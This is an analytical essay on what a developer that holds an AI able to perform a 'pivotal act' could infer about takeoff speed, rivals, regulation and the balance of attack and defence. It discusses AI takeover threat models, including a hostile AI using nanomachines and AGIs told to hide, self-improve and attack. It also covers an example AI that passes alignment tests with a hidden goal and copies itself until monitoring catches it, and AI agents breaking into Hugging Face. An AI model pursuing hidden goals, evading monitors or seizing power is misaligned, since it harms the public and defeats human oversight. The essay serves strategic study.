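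He concluded that timelines must be short, because the developer already has the AI and everyone else should be close behind. He also concluded that takeoff must be fast, because the AI is so capable, and that existing regulation must have been insufficient, because it didn't stop the developer.

Alexander drew these conclusions in a few lines, without numbers. Each needs an extra premise, which is easier to see when the argument is written using conditional probabilities. They all assume that the developer is right about what its AI can do.

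### Fast takeoff

Call a world fast or slow according to its takeoff, and let C be the event that a developer finds itself able to perform a pivotal act. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a fast world once C has happened:

P(fast | C) = P(C | fast) × P(fast) / [P(C | fast) × P(fast) + P(C | slow) × P(slow)]

Suppose the developer initially gave a fast takeoff a 20 per cent chance, and that the capability arises in 10 per cent of fast worlds and 0.5 per cent of slow ones. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 200 are fast and 800 are slow. The capability arises in 20 of the fast ones and 4 of the slow ones. A developer who has it is in one of those 24 worlds, so the chance of a fast takeoff is 20/24, or about 83 per cent.

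These numbers are only an illustration, and changing them shows which ones matter.

| Chance of fast takeoff beforehand | Capability arises in fast worlds | Capability arises in slow worlds | Share of all worlds with the capability | Chance of fast takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 83% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 51% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 95% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.24% | 83% |
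| 20% | 10% | 2% | 3.6% | 56% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 6.0% | 33% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Alexander's conclusion depends on how many times more often the capability arises in fast worlds than in slow ones. In the first row it arises twenty times as often, which raises the odds of a fast world from 1 to 4 to 5 to 1. If it arose equally often in both, the developer would learn nothing about takeoff from having it. Alexander mentioned the capability's rarity, but making it ten times rarer everywhere doesn't change the result, as the fourth row shows.

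Other writers usually reason in the opposite direction, from the speed of takeoff to what a leading developer could do, and their arguments help fill in the second and third columns. In an essay for the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, Ajeya Cotra measures takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in each calendar year once AI could do all the intellectual work of the world's scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and soon afterwards creates technology that would have taken people centuries. A six-month lead in AI could then become a lead of centuries in weapons, and the country that had it could probably impose its will on everyone else. People who expect no takeoff think research might go modestly faster, so a six-month lead in AI would remain a lead of roughly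 six months in technology.

That is a good reason to think the capability is much rarer in the second kind of world. But Cotra also describes a "slow" takeoff in which the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years of automated science, and it is much less obvious that nobody could perform a pivotal act then. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that somebody could. He suggested that for much of history a thirty-year lead in technology was not enough to dominate everyone else, but that during and after the Industrial Revolution it was. If AI speeds up progress by another factor of 10 to 100, a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years might be enough. Anyone persuaded by this would use something like the second-to-last row of the table, where the probability of fast takeoff given the capability is only 33 per cent.

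The result also depends on how fast and slow takeoff are defined. One definition calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen calls this definition arbitrary and sees no reason to think about the worlds that meet it separately from those that don't. Alexander later moved away from a simple division. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he compared AI progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still very steep. In the model he was discussing, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. A developer in that world might gain the capability without any sudden jump, so the capability is better evidence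 that progress is quick than that it is abrupt.

### Whether everyone else is close behind

One developer's success doesn't automatically mean that others will succeed soon. Suppose ten groups are trying to build the same AI, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of managing it in any given year. After the first group succeeds, the chance that at least one of the other nine will do so within a year is

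1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%

It was also 61 per cent before, so the first group has learned nothing about its rivals.

Now suppose that all ten groups use the same basic method and nobody knows whether it works. There is a 50 per cent chance that it does, in which case each group has a 20 per cent chance of success a year. If it doesn't, no group ever succeeds. At the start, the chance that at least one of the other nine groups succeeds within a year is about 43 per cent. Once the first group succeeds, its members learn that the method works, which raises their estimate of that chance to about 87 per cent.

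Alexander's first conclusion requires the main uncertainty to be one that all developers share, such as whether a known type of system becomes dangerous when somebody trains a large enough one. That is reasonable for companies that buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire each other's staff, but less so if the capability came from one secret insight. This creates some tension in MIRI's outlook, because if AGI depends on a new invention, the inventor is less likely to have rivals only a few months behind. For rivals to catch up, the secret would have to leak or somebody else would have to rediscover it.

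The conclusions about timing and speed also overlap. Cotra notes that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect a longer wait for fully automated science. A developer who has become more confident of a fast takeoff has therefore already counted some of the evidence for short timelines, and shouldn't count it again.

### Rivals who are close behind and still too weak

Alexander's first two conclusions could both be consistent with the capability if a short lead were enough to stop the other projects. One commenter described an extreme case in which the second project is a day behind, and the first project's AI could gain total power over the physical world in a millisecond. Otherwise, projects close behind should be nearly as strong, and it is hard to see how one developer could stop them all.

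The conflict goes away once one separates a lead in time from an advantage in ability. If every developer's ability doubles in time t, and the leader is ahead by time L, the leader's ability is larger than the next developer's by a factor of

R = 2^(L/t)

With a lead of three months, the advantage depends enormously on the doubling time:

| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead |
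|---|---|
| Year | 1.2 times |
| Four months | 1.7 times |
| Month | 8 times |
| Week | About 8,000 times |

If ability doubled every two hours, a project with a one-day lead would be about 4,000 times as capable as its rival. When progress is fast enough, a rival can be close behind in time and still have no hope of competing.

By the same formula, if stopping every rival takes an advantage of 1,000 times, the lead must be about ten doubling times, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That could be a ten-week lead with weekly doubling or a ten-year lead with yearly doubling, and the developer can't tell which from the capability alone. To conclude that takeoff is fast, the developer must also know that its lead is short, based on what it knows about its competitors. A hidden ten-year lead seems very unlikely among today's AI companies, so the premise of a short lead is easy to grant, but Alexander's argument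 depends heavily on it.

Kokotajlo's original argument also assumed that the lead stays the same length as progress speeds up. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage) corrects this, explaining that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. In his simple model, each project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use. A project can either publish an idea, making it available to all, or hoard it.

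If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's advantage in capability grows as the projects accelerate, but its lead in time stays the same. Similarly, if two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public sources, most of its acceleration comes from ideas that help both projects equally. Its advantage in capability then grows only slightly, and its lead in time shrinks a lot.

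Solving the formula for the lead gives the same result:

L = t × log₂ R

If ability doubles every year, a developer with twice its rival's ability is one year ahead. If shared progress speeds up until ability doubles every month, the same twofold advantage is a lead of one month. To stay a year ahead, the developer would need about 4,000 times (2¹²) its rival's ability. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

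This partly supports Alexander's argument, because rivals get closer in calendar time whenever shared progress speeds up. But it also means that a fast takeoff does not by itself give anyone the capability, since all developers get stronger together if most of the progress is shared. A developer that could stop all the others would therefore learn a fourth thing, which Alexander did not mention: much of the recent progress happened within its own organization and has not spread to its rivals.

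Kokotajlo thought this was possible. He guessed that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. One reader suggested that hoarding would be easier than in the past, because leaks and spying depend on people and so may not speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

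### What regulation failed to do

The developer needs to know whether regulation will stop other developers, and that depends on what the rules are for. The third conclusion seems to follow logically because regulation meant to stop this developer has evidently failed, but that failure doesn't settle whether regulation will stop the others.

Suppose a careful developer works under a licensing system that it thinks has a 30 per cent chance of being effective. An effective system would approve 80 per cent of careful developers and reject careless ones, while an ineffective one would approve everyone. Approval should lower the developer's estimate only from 30 to about 26 per cent, because careful developers usually get through an effective system too. If the law were instead a ban on all such AI, and an effective ban would stop 95 per cent of projects, getting through should lower the estimate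 from 30 to about 2 per cent. Getting through therefore supports Alexander's conclusion strongly under a ban but barely under licensing. In both cases, the developer learns much less about the law in other countries than about the law where it operates.

In 2022 one commenter thought the capability would reveal nothing about regulation, because regulation was basically non-existent and would probably stay that way. He argued that any enforced rule that made AGI hard to build in practice would have to be more or less a ban on computers, or at least on programming. By January 2026 there were enough rules to warrant a guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama, Chen and Xu, 2026), which covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice. SB 53, for example, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks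 and report serious incidents. A developer could do all that and still build an AI able to perform a pivotal act. The developer's success would show that nobody had passed a law meant to prevent it, but not that a law like SB 53 had failed at its own purpose.

The companies have also discussed limiting themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan (2026), Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic, welcomed the idea on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own figures. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements,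 and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. He also noted that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore stay under a limit on loss while its AI became much more capable, so it would need other measurements as well.

If every leading company adopted such limits, a developer that had the capability would know that it had crossed one or that the limits were too loose. As of early December 2026, the limits were only a proposal. Alexander's remark about regulation therefore still applies, though mostly because of what an observer can already see without any special AI.

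### Whether the news would come too late to matter

The same commenter objected to the idea that a developer would suddenly notice the capability and change its mind, arguing that a competent reasoner would have reached Alexander's conclusions long before the AI was finished. The developer would have watched earlier versions improve, seen how much of its research was done by AI, and read the law.

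In the first example, the capability had a 2.4 per cent chance of arising. A developer that expected this and didn't get the capability should lower its estimate of fast takeoff from 20 to 18 per cent. This small but likely decrease balances the large but unlikely increase that would follow from getting the capability. But if the developer already thinks on Monday that the AI will very probably be ready by Friday, it should make most of the increase on Monday and raise its estimate only slightly more when the AI is ready.

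The objection is right about ideal reasoners, but it only means that they would reach Alexander's conclusions earlier. Real forecasters often wait too long to change their estimates. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that this led many people to shorten their timelines. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz had done most of his own updating earlier. He told readers who were now shortening their timelines a lot that this was probably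 wise, but meant their previous estimates had been wrong.

Outsiders could more easily miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that it is visible only if you include models that companies haven't released. On Cotra's fast view, physical technology also barely changes while AI is improving itself, so the public could see little before the capability existed. The developer would then know much more than the governments it might hope to persuade.

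The commenter also objects that hacking might disable every rival without a fast takeoff. If so, the capability is more likely in slow worlds than the example assumes. Raising that figure to 2 per cent lowers the example's chance of fast takeoff from 83 to 56 per cent, and raising it to 5 per cent lowers the chance to 33 per cent.

The strength of this argument depends on what the AI can do to its rivals. Alexander wrote about an AI that could destroy all competing projects, but a project whose computers stop working can often restart from backups. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, destroyed perhaps a tenth of them, even though its makers had a single, well-known target. A temporary setback for rivals isn't a pivotal act, so an AI that could do no more than that would not place its owner in Alexander's small fraction of worlds. If the AI could keep every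 rival project shut down for as long as necessary, despite their best efforts to recover, the case for a fast takeoff would be much stronger.

### A norm for whoever comes upon the capability

Alexander used his argument to defend acting on the capability if one has it, though he did not want people to seek it out. He suggested spreading a norm that a good person who cares about the world, and who happens to come upon an AI able to perform a pivotal act, should use it to perform one.

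He doubted that this would make the race between developers worse. People who want to seize power can already try without anyone's permission, so the norm would change only what well-meaning developers do. Well-meaning developers should be equally happy for any of them to get there first, so they would have no reason to race one another. He admitted that "good" and "bad" were very simplistic terms, but he didn't think a more realistic morality would change the calculation much. It might change the calculation quite a lot, because developers tend to consider themselves good and to be unsure about the others. Critch's deeper complaint was that nobody just stumbles on such a capability, since an organisation needs years to prepare to use it.

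Alexander was more worried that somebody would act before being sure that their own AI was aligned. He regarded this as a matter for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, comparing the risk of acting now with the risk that somebody else builds a misaligned AI in the meantime. Let a₀ be the chance that the developer's AI causes a catastrophe if used today, aₓ the chance after x more months of safety work, and r the chance that another project causes one during those months. Waiting is better if

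r + (1 − r) × aₓ < a₀

Suppose that six months of work would reduce the developer's own risk of causing a catastrophe from 30 to 10 per cent. If rivals have a 15 per cent chance of causing one in that time, the total risk of waiting is 23.5 per cent, which is less than the 30 per cent risk of acting now, so the developer should wait. If the rivals' chance is 40 per cent, the total risk of waiting is 46 per cent, and the developer should act now. The two options are equally risky when the rivals' chance is about 22 per cent.

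Alexander's conclusions about the world mostly affect r. Close rivals and weak regulation both make waiting more dangerous, which is why he thought the capability gave its owner a reason to use it. But a fast takeoff also affects a₀. If the AI became powerful within weeks, its developers have had little time to study it, and what they learned from weaker versions may no longer apply. A fast takeoff therefore makes the decision more urgent, but it should also make the developers less confident that their AI will do as they ask. The inference is a reason to take the decision seriously, but it doesn't settle whether to act. In the example, if a₀ were 60 per cent instead of 30, and six months of work still brought it down to 10, the developer should wait even with r at 40 per cent.

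Alexander asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased when comparing these risks. One reason is that the teams will disagree. If several have the capability and each estimates its own a₀, the team with the largest underestimate is the most likely to act first.

### Bensinger's stronger version

Rob Bensinger, who quoted Alexander's comment, was more confident than Alexander that the first AGI systems would be capable enough to perform a pivotal act, though he regarded aligning them as a separate matter. He therefore wanted AGI developers to take the option seriously earlier and to put such scenarios at the centre of their strategic thinking. He said that people who did not share his confidence should endorse something like Alexander's position.

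On this view, the capability no longer suggests that a world is unusual. Suppose someone gives fast takeoff a 90 per cent chance and expects the capability in 80 per cent of fast worlds and 0.5 per cent of slow ones. The capability then arises in 72 per cent of all worlds. Discovering it would raise their confidence in a fast takeoff from 90 per cent to 99.9 per cent, so they would learn little from it. Bensinger's case for planning therefore depends on his having believed most of the conclusions from the beginning, rather than on Alexander's inference.

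He gave two reasons for believing them. First, AGI is an invention, and inventions go from not working to working at particular times. Second, he shared Yudkowsky's view that skill spreads across related problems, so an AI that is excellent at physics could probably become at least a passable chemist. Bensinger argued that if AGI arrives suddenly and is useful for nearly everything, people will need to act fast, and there will be workable ways to end the acute risk period quickly.

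Jan Kulveit noticed that Bensinger and others at MIRI expected sudden changes in how AI systems work, sudden jumps in what they can do, and a sudden rescue if there was any rescue at all. He suspected that a general inclination to expect discontinuity lay behind all these beliefs and drew people to arguments that supported it. Bensinger replied that he had no such general assumption, and that some things change smoothly while others don't. Kulveit's suspicion is still relevant to every row of the table above, because nobody has measured how often the capability arises in fast or slow worlds. The same intuition can therefore supply both the starting probability and the figures that are supposed to test it.

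Kulveit guessed that pivotal acts planned as such had a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave about the same chance to humanity being saved by Critch's alternative, a pivotal process. Bensinger argued that even someone who saw only a 10 per cent chance that a pivotal act would be necessary should want people to have thought about it in advance. He compared the situation to the early years of nuclear weapons, which led governments to adopt mutually assured destruction, a strategy that was extreme and new at the time. He wanted people to investigate whether they could avoid intervening against other projects, rather than assume they would never face the choice.

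This is a good argument for thinking about such worlds even if they are improbable, but a weaker one for centring a company's strategy on them. How much planning an improbable scenario deserves depends on how bad it would be, how much the planning would help, and how much other work it would displace. Another participant in the 2022 debate doubted that the first thing people called AGI would be that powerful. A developer who agrees with him has reason to prepare Alexander's norm and then put most of its effort into other things.

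*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that the more reliably a smarter AI defeats one with greater material resources, the more necessary a pre-emptive pivotal act becomes. Like Bensinger's argument, this one infers the need for an act from the state of the world, though from a different feature of it, and would apply before anyone had the capability to perform one.

### The pace of progress in 2026

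Nobody has announced an AI that could perform a pivotal act, but evidence about the pace of progress can change the probability that a developer starts with. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

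OpenAI's figures show a sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 and tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The models' loss, measured as log perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research, and then trained larger models on computing power it already had. This delayed progress would look like a permanent speed-up in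 the data, but it would end once OpenAI had caught up. gw considers this the leading explanation, but not a certain one. It wouldn't account for the acceleration at Anthropic.

Other measures also suggest that progress has sped up. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

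The best-known measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR (2026) reported that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. If one treats the time horizon as a measure of ability, a three-month lead multiplies ability by about 1.3 at the older rate and 1.7 at the newer one. For a three-month lead to multiply ability by 1,000, the doubling time would have to be about nine days.

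The time horizon is an imperfect proxy for ability, however, because an AI that can work on tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as powerful. It is also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse on them. For example, the models designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research keeps depending on this kind of judgement, AI may continue to speed it up without ever taking it over.

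Forecasts have nevertheless changed quickly. In February, Thomas Kwa predicted in *A simpler AI timelines model* (2026) that AI would do 99 per cent of AI research and development by about 2032. In November, Mowshowitz quoted the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

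This evidence should raise the chance of a fast takeoff by an amount that depends on how surprising the evidence would be in a slow one. If the acceleration of 2026 is twice as likely in a fast world as in a slow one, a starting estimate of 20 per cent rises to 33 per cent. Discovering the capability would then raise it to 91 per cent, compared with 83 per cent without the earlier evidence. If gw is right about OpenAI, and Anthropic's acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, the starting estimate should hardly change.

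The evidence supports short timelines more than it supports a takeoff that would make a short lead decisive. At twice the earlier pace, a three-month lead is worth six months of earlier progress, or about four to nine months given METR's range. In Cotra's fast scenario, a six-month lead is worth centuries of progress.

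## What the capability would reveal about attack, defence and rivals

A developer that could stop every other AI project by force would learn that the other projects' defences don't work against its AI. Scott Alexander's inference about timing, speed and regulation left this out. The developer would then have to ask whether the next group to build such an AI could do the same to everyone else, including the first developer.

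### When somebody has to strike first

In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, the LessWrong writer Eli Tyre starts from Yudkowsky's story of a hostile AI that kills everyone with nanomachines. Tyre asks which features of the story make it necessary to act before such an AI exists. In the story, attacking with nanomachines is much easier than defending against them, a smarter AI beats one with more resources, and anyone who knows how can develop the weapon for a few hundred dollars. Tyre concludes that the world needs a pre-emptive act if there is at least one way of fighting for which

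(attack beats defence, or intelligence beats resources) and (the means are cheap, or easy to hide)

The world is safe without a pre-emptive act only if no weapon meets the condition, including weapons nobody has thought of yet. Tyre's peaceful alternative is a network of fairly well-aligned AIs that jointly punish any AI that turns to violence. It also requires that the most capable AI not be far ahead of the second, and that the AIs not conspire with one another.

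In 1998, the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed measuring the balance between attack and defence as a ratio of costs. If an attacker has to spend three dollars for every dollar the defender spends, defence has the advantage. The ratio depends on who is attacking whom and on the attacker's goal, so it can be easy to ruin a country that would be hard to conquer.

To explain the balance between intelligence and resources, Tyre imagines two AIs that command fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and asks how many extra drones the duller AI would need. A model of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War gives one possible answer. A fleet's strength is the effectiveness of each drone, e, times the square of the number of drones, N:

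strength = e × N²

If better tactics make the smarter AI's drones four times as effective, the other AI can match it with only twice as many, so battles of this kind favour the richer side. Codebreaking can be very different, because any number of ordinary codebreakers may fail to find a mathematical weakness that takes unusual insight to see.

Nuclear weapons show why it matters how hard a weapon is to build and to hide. Little can stop a nuclear strike except the threat of retaliation, yet only about nine states have the weapons, because uranium is scarce and the work is difficult and hard to conceal. Tyre contrasts this with a scenario from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion from ordinary materials. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white or grey, but a black ball would be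 a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone forbids, or solve serious global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use a terrible weapon.

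Bostrom claimed only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis was false. Besides the cheap weapon, he described a "safe first strike", in which a few powerful actors can each destroy the others and have reason to strike first. The few hundred dollars' worth of nanomachines that worried Tyre are like the cheap weapon, while a developer that could shut down all its rivals is in a position more like the safe first strike. Bostrom's main remedies were much stronger policing and global governance, and a lone developer would have to take on some of the powers of a state to provide either.

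Governments might be able to ban a weapon that is expensive and conspicuous. But Tyre points out that they would have to guess which weapons the next generation of AIs will make possible, and ban those in advance. If they could do that, they could just ban AGI, which Tyre calls "the master adversarial technology".

### The attacker chooses where to fight

Tyre thinks the condition for a pre-emptive act probably holds, because of adverse selection. The term comes from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy tend to be those who will cost the insurer most. In war, an aggressor can choose how and where to attack, and the defender has to hold wherever the attack comes. If only one front favours attack, the aggressor will use it. Likewise, if intelligence beats resources in only one domain, a smart AI will begin there and use its gains to become rich enough to win in the others.

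Suppose there are twenty fronts, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being open to a decisive attack. The chance that at least one is open is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An attacker that picks one front at random still succeeds 5 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for one that can tell which front is open. Adverse selection therefore helps a much smarter attacker far more than an average one, which is Tyre's basic reason for thinking that a conflict with a superintelligence is lethal.

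The attack need not be sudden. If defenders blocked attacks that used nanotechnology, hacking or manipulation, the AI could spend months or years beating the stock market or selling better products, then fight an ordinary war once it could afford more drones than everyone else.

One of Tyre's readers objected that by this logic Russia should have had no trouble with Ukraine, since it could choose among many ways to attack. German submarines also nearly cut off Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost. Tyre was unsure, but offered two possible explanations. The first is that aggressors usually want to conquer their victims, not annihilate them, and Russia could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons if that were its aim. The second is that very one-sided conflicts end quickly or never start, so the wars people remember are mostly ones in which neither side had a great advantage.

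The remark about conquest is awkward for pivotal acts, because a developer that wants to stop other projects without killing anyone has a limited aim, like Russia's, and can't attack on most of the fronts open to a hostile AI. Wars of conquest are therefore a better guide to the developer's prospects than to those of an AI that doesn't care who survives.

Tyre also describes how each new weapon dominates until somebody finds an answer to it. Cannons dominated naval warfare until the ironclad, and submarines had the advantage over merchant ships until the convoy. Missile submarines now protect a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but machine learning may make it possible to find them. Even if defence has the advantage when the first AI scientists appear, Tyre expects the next generation to change the technology within months, which "re-rolls the dice". The same history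 is some comfort to defenders, since they did find answers to cannons and submarines, but they had time to look because losing ships didn't end the world.

### Running the argument backwards

Tyre argues from conditions in the world to the need for a pivotal act. A developer that has the capability to perform one can use that fact to infer conditions in the world, but it learns less about attack and defence than one might expect.

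Suppose an attacker wins when its ability is more than k times the defender's. If k is below 1, attack is easier than defence. If the leading developer is R times as able as the next one, the leader can stop the next developer when R > k, and the next developer can stop the leader when 1/R > k.

| Advantage an attacker needs (k) | Leader's advantage (R) | Can the leader stop the next developer? | Can the next developer stop the leader? |
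|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 1.5 | No | No |

The capability rules out only the bottom row. It shows that R is greater than k, which could be because attack is easy or because the leader is far ahead. If k is 5 and R is 10, defence has a large advantage but the leader can still win. The leader is also quite safe in that case, and could use its AI to protect others for as long as it stays ahead. The developers have the strongest reason to strike first in the top row, where each could defeat the other.

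Most organisations don't develop AI, though, and the computers of a hospital or an electricity grid don't become safer every time an AI company trains a better model. If the leader's present AI could overwhelm them, the next developer's AI could too once it reached the same level, even if the leader had moved far ahead by then. A hostile AI would probably attack targets like these, so the next developer's AI may endanger the public without threatening the leader.

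A company would also learn more from having the capability than a superpower would. A government with missiles could wreck many data centres without AI, so its ability to do so is no evidence about the power of intelligence or the availability of cheap weapons. If a company with a few thousand employees could do it, then either attack is easy or intelligence makes up for a large shortage of resources, and the means must be cheap by the standards of states. If nobody tried to stop the company, the means were probably easy to hide as well. Such a company would have confirmed most of Tyre's condition, at least for attacks on AI projects.

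But AI projects may be unusually easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware with fragile supply chains, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. An AI that could disable those buildings might still be unable to start a pandemic or beat an army. That would be fairly good news for everyone else, since governments could also halt a dangerous project before it was finished.

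Acts that don't involve force reveal much less. A developer whose AI can upload researchers learns that the AI is extremely good at neuroscience and engineering, but learns nothing about anyone's security, because scanning a willing colleague's brain doesn't require overcoming any defence. If a second developer could do it too, there would be a second team of fast researchers, which is much less worrying than a second owner of a weapon. Strong intelligence enhancement implies even less, since geneticists might achieve it without AI. Bensinger's suggestion that uploads could watch AI projects around the world and intervene is an exception, because intervening would require some way of overcoming resistance. Mass persuasion also reveals a weakness, because it shows that people's judgement is a poor defence against the AI's arguments. The next developer with this ability could persuade the public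 to repeal the laws that the first campaign had won.

### Whether defenders could hold

Even a developer that is sure its own AI is aligned has to consider what later AIs will do. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, asked in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) whether well-behaved AGIs could protect people from ones that careless developers build afterwards. He was pessimistic, because destroying things tends to be easier than protecting them and a hostile AI could set off existing nuclear arsenals. The people controlling a well-behaved AGI also have to respect laws and public opinion, and may not trust it enough to give it sweeping powers, while a runaway AGI would face no such limits.

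Seth Herd argued in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that AGI would be dangerous even if people kept control of it. He expected successful alignment to produce AGIs that follow their owners' orders. If takeoff is fairly slow, stopping all the other projects would be risky or bloody, so the first owners would probably not do it, and more and more people would get AGIs. Any of them could tell their AGI to hide, improve itself and attack, and whoever did so first would probably win. Herd compared this to a one-round prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which nobody can punish a betrayal afterwards. He did not think this outcome was inevitable.

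Herd's scenario needs conditions much like Tyre's. An owner has to be able to prepare in secret, and going first has to beat having more allies and computers. If a small head start can't overcome most of the world's resources, one treacherous owner among fifty would lose. This is another reason it matters whether a developer's capability comes from easy attack or from a large lead. If attack is easy, the first owners can expect Herd's dilemma as AGIs spread, but if the developer only has a large lead, later owners with similar AIs may be able to hold each other off.

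*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, by Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), makes the most systematic case for defence that takes these worries seriously. Otto is Otto Barten, who also proposed the gentler demonstration. The paper recommends the "Swiss cheese model", in which several imperfect layers of protection overlap so that one layer covers the holes in another. In an invented example, an AI that runs warehouses passes every alignment test despite having a hidden goal of gaining more control, and starts to copy itself into other systems. Network security and AI monitoring each detect something odd, and people shut the AI down before it has spread far.

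Layers can make a big difference. Suppose each layer stops 80 per cent of attacks, and an attacker can try twenty fronts. With one layer on each, the chance that at least one attack gets through is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. With three independent layers, only 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of attacks succeed on a given front, and the chance that any of the twenty does is

1 − 0.992²⁰ ≈ 15%

The layers must fail independently, however, and a clever attacker will look for weaknesses they share. Otto and SammyDMartin recognise this in their "single domain theorem", which holds that the entire defence fails if offence wins in even one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. They also make Byrnes's point about the law, but add that a lawful AI might have more money, public trust and help from the authorities. They think early attackers may be weak, because an AI that expects its developers to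 replace it within months has reason to act before it is confident of winning. Defenders might therefore get some practice against AIs they can beat. They conclude that the balance between offence and defence remains uncertain, so the world could face an existential threat even after somebody solves alignment.

Computer security is the only domain with much evidence from 2026, and that evidence is mixed. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Attack is cheap in this case, and publishing a fix helps attackers find the flaw. Faster updates would remove much of that advantage, since the attack works only on users who don't yet have the fix.

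There is also some evidence in favour of defence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the previous version of the same downloadable model, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Both could be right about different defenders. An AI company has engineers who can respond the same day, so its experience is a poor guide to how hospitals would fare.

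### What rival states should already have done

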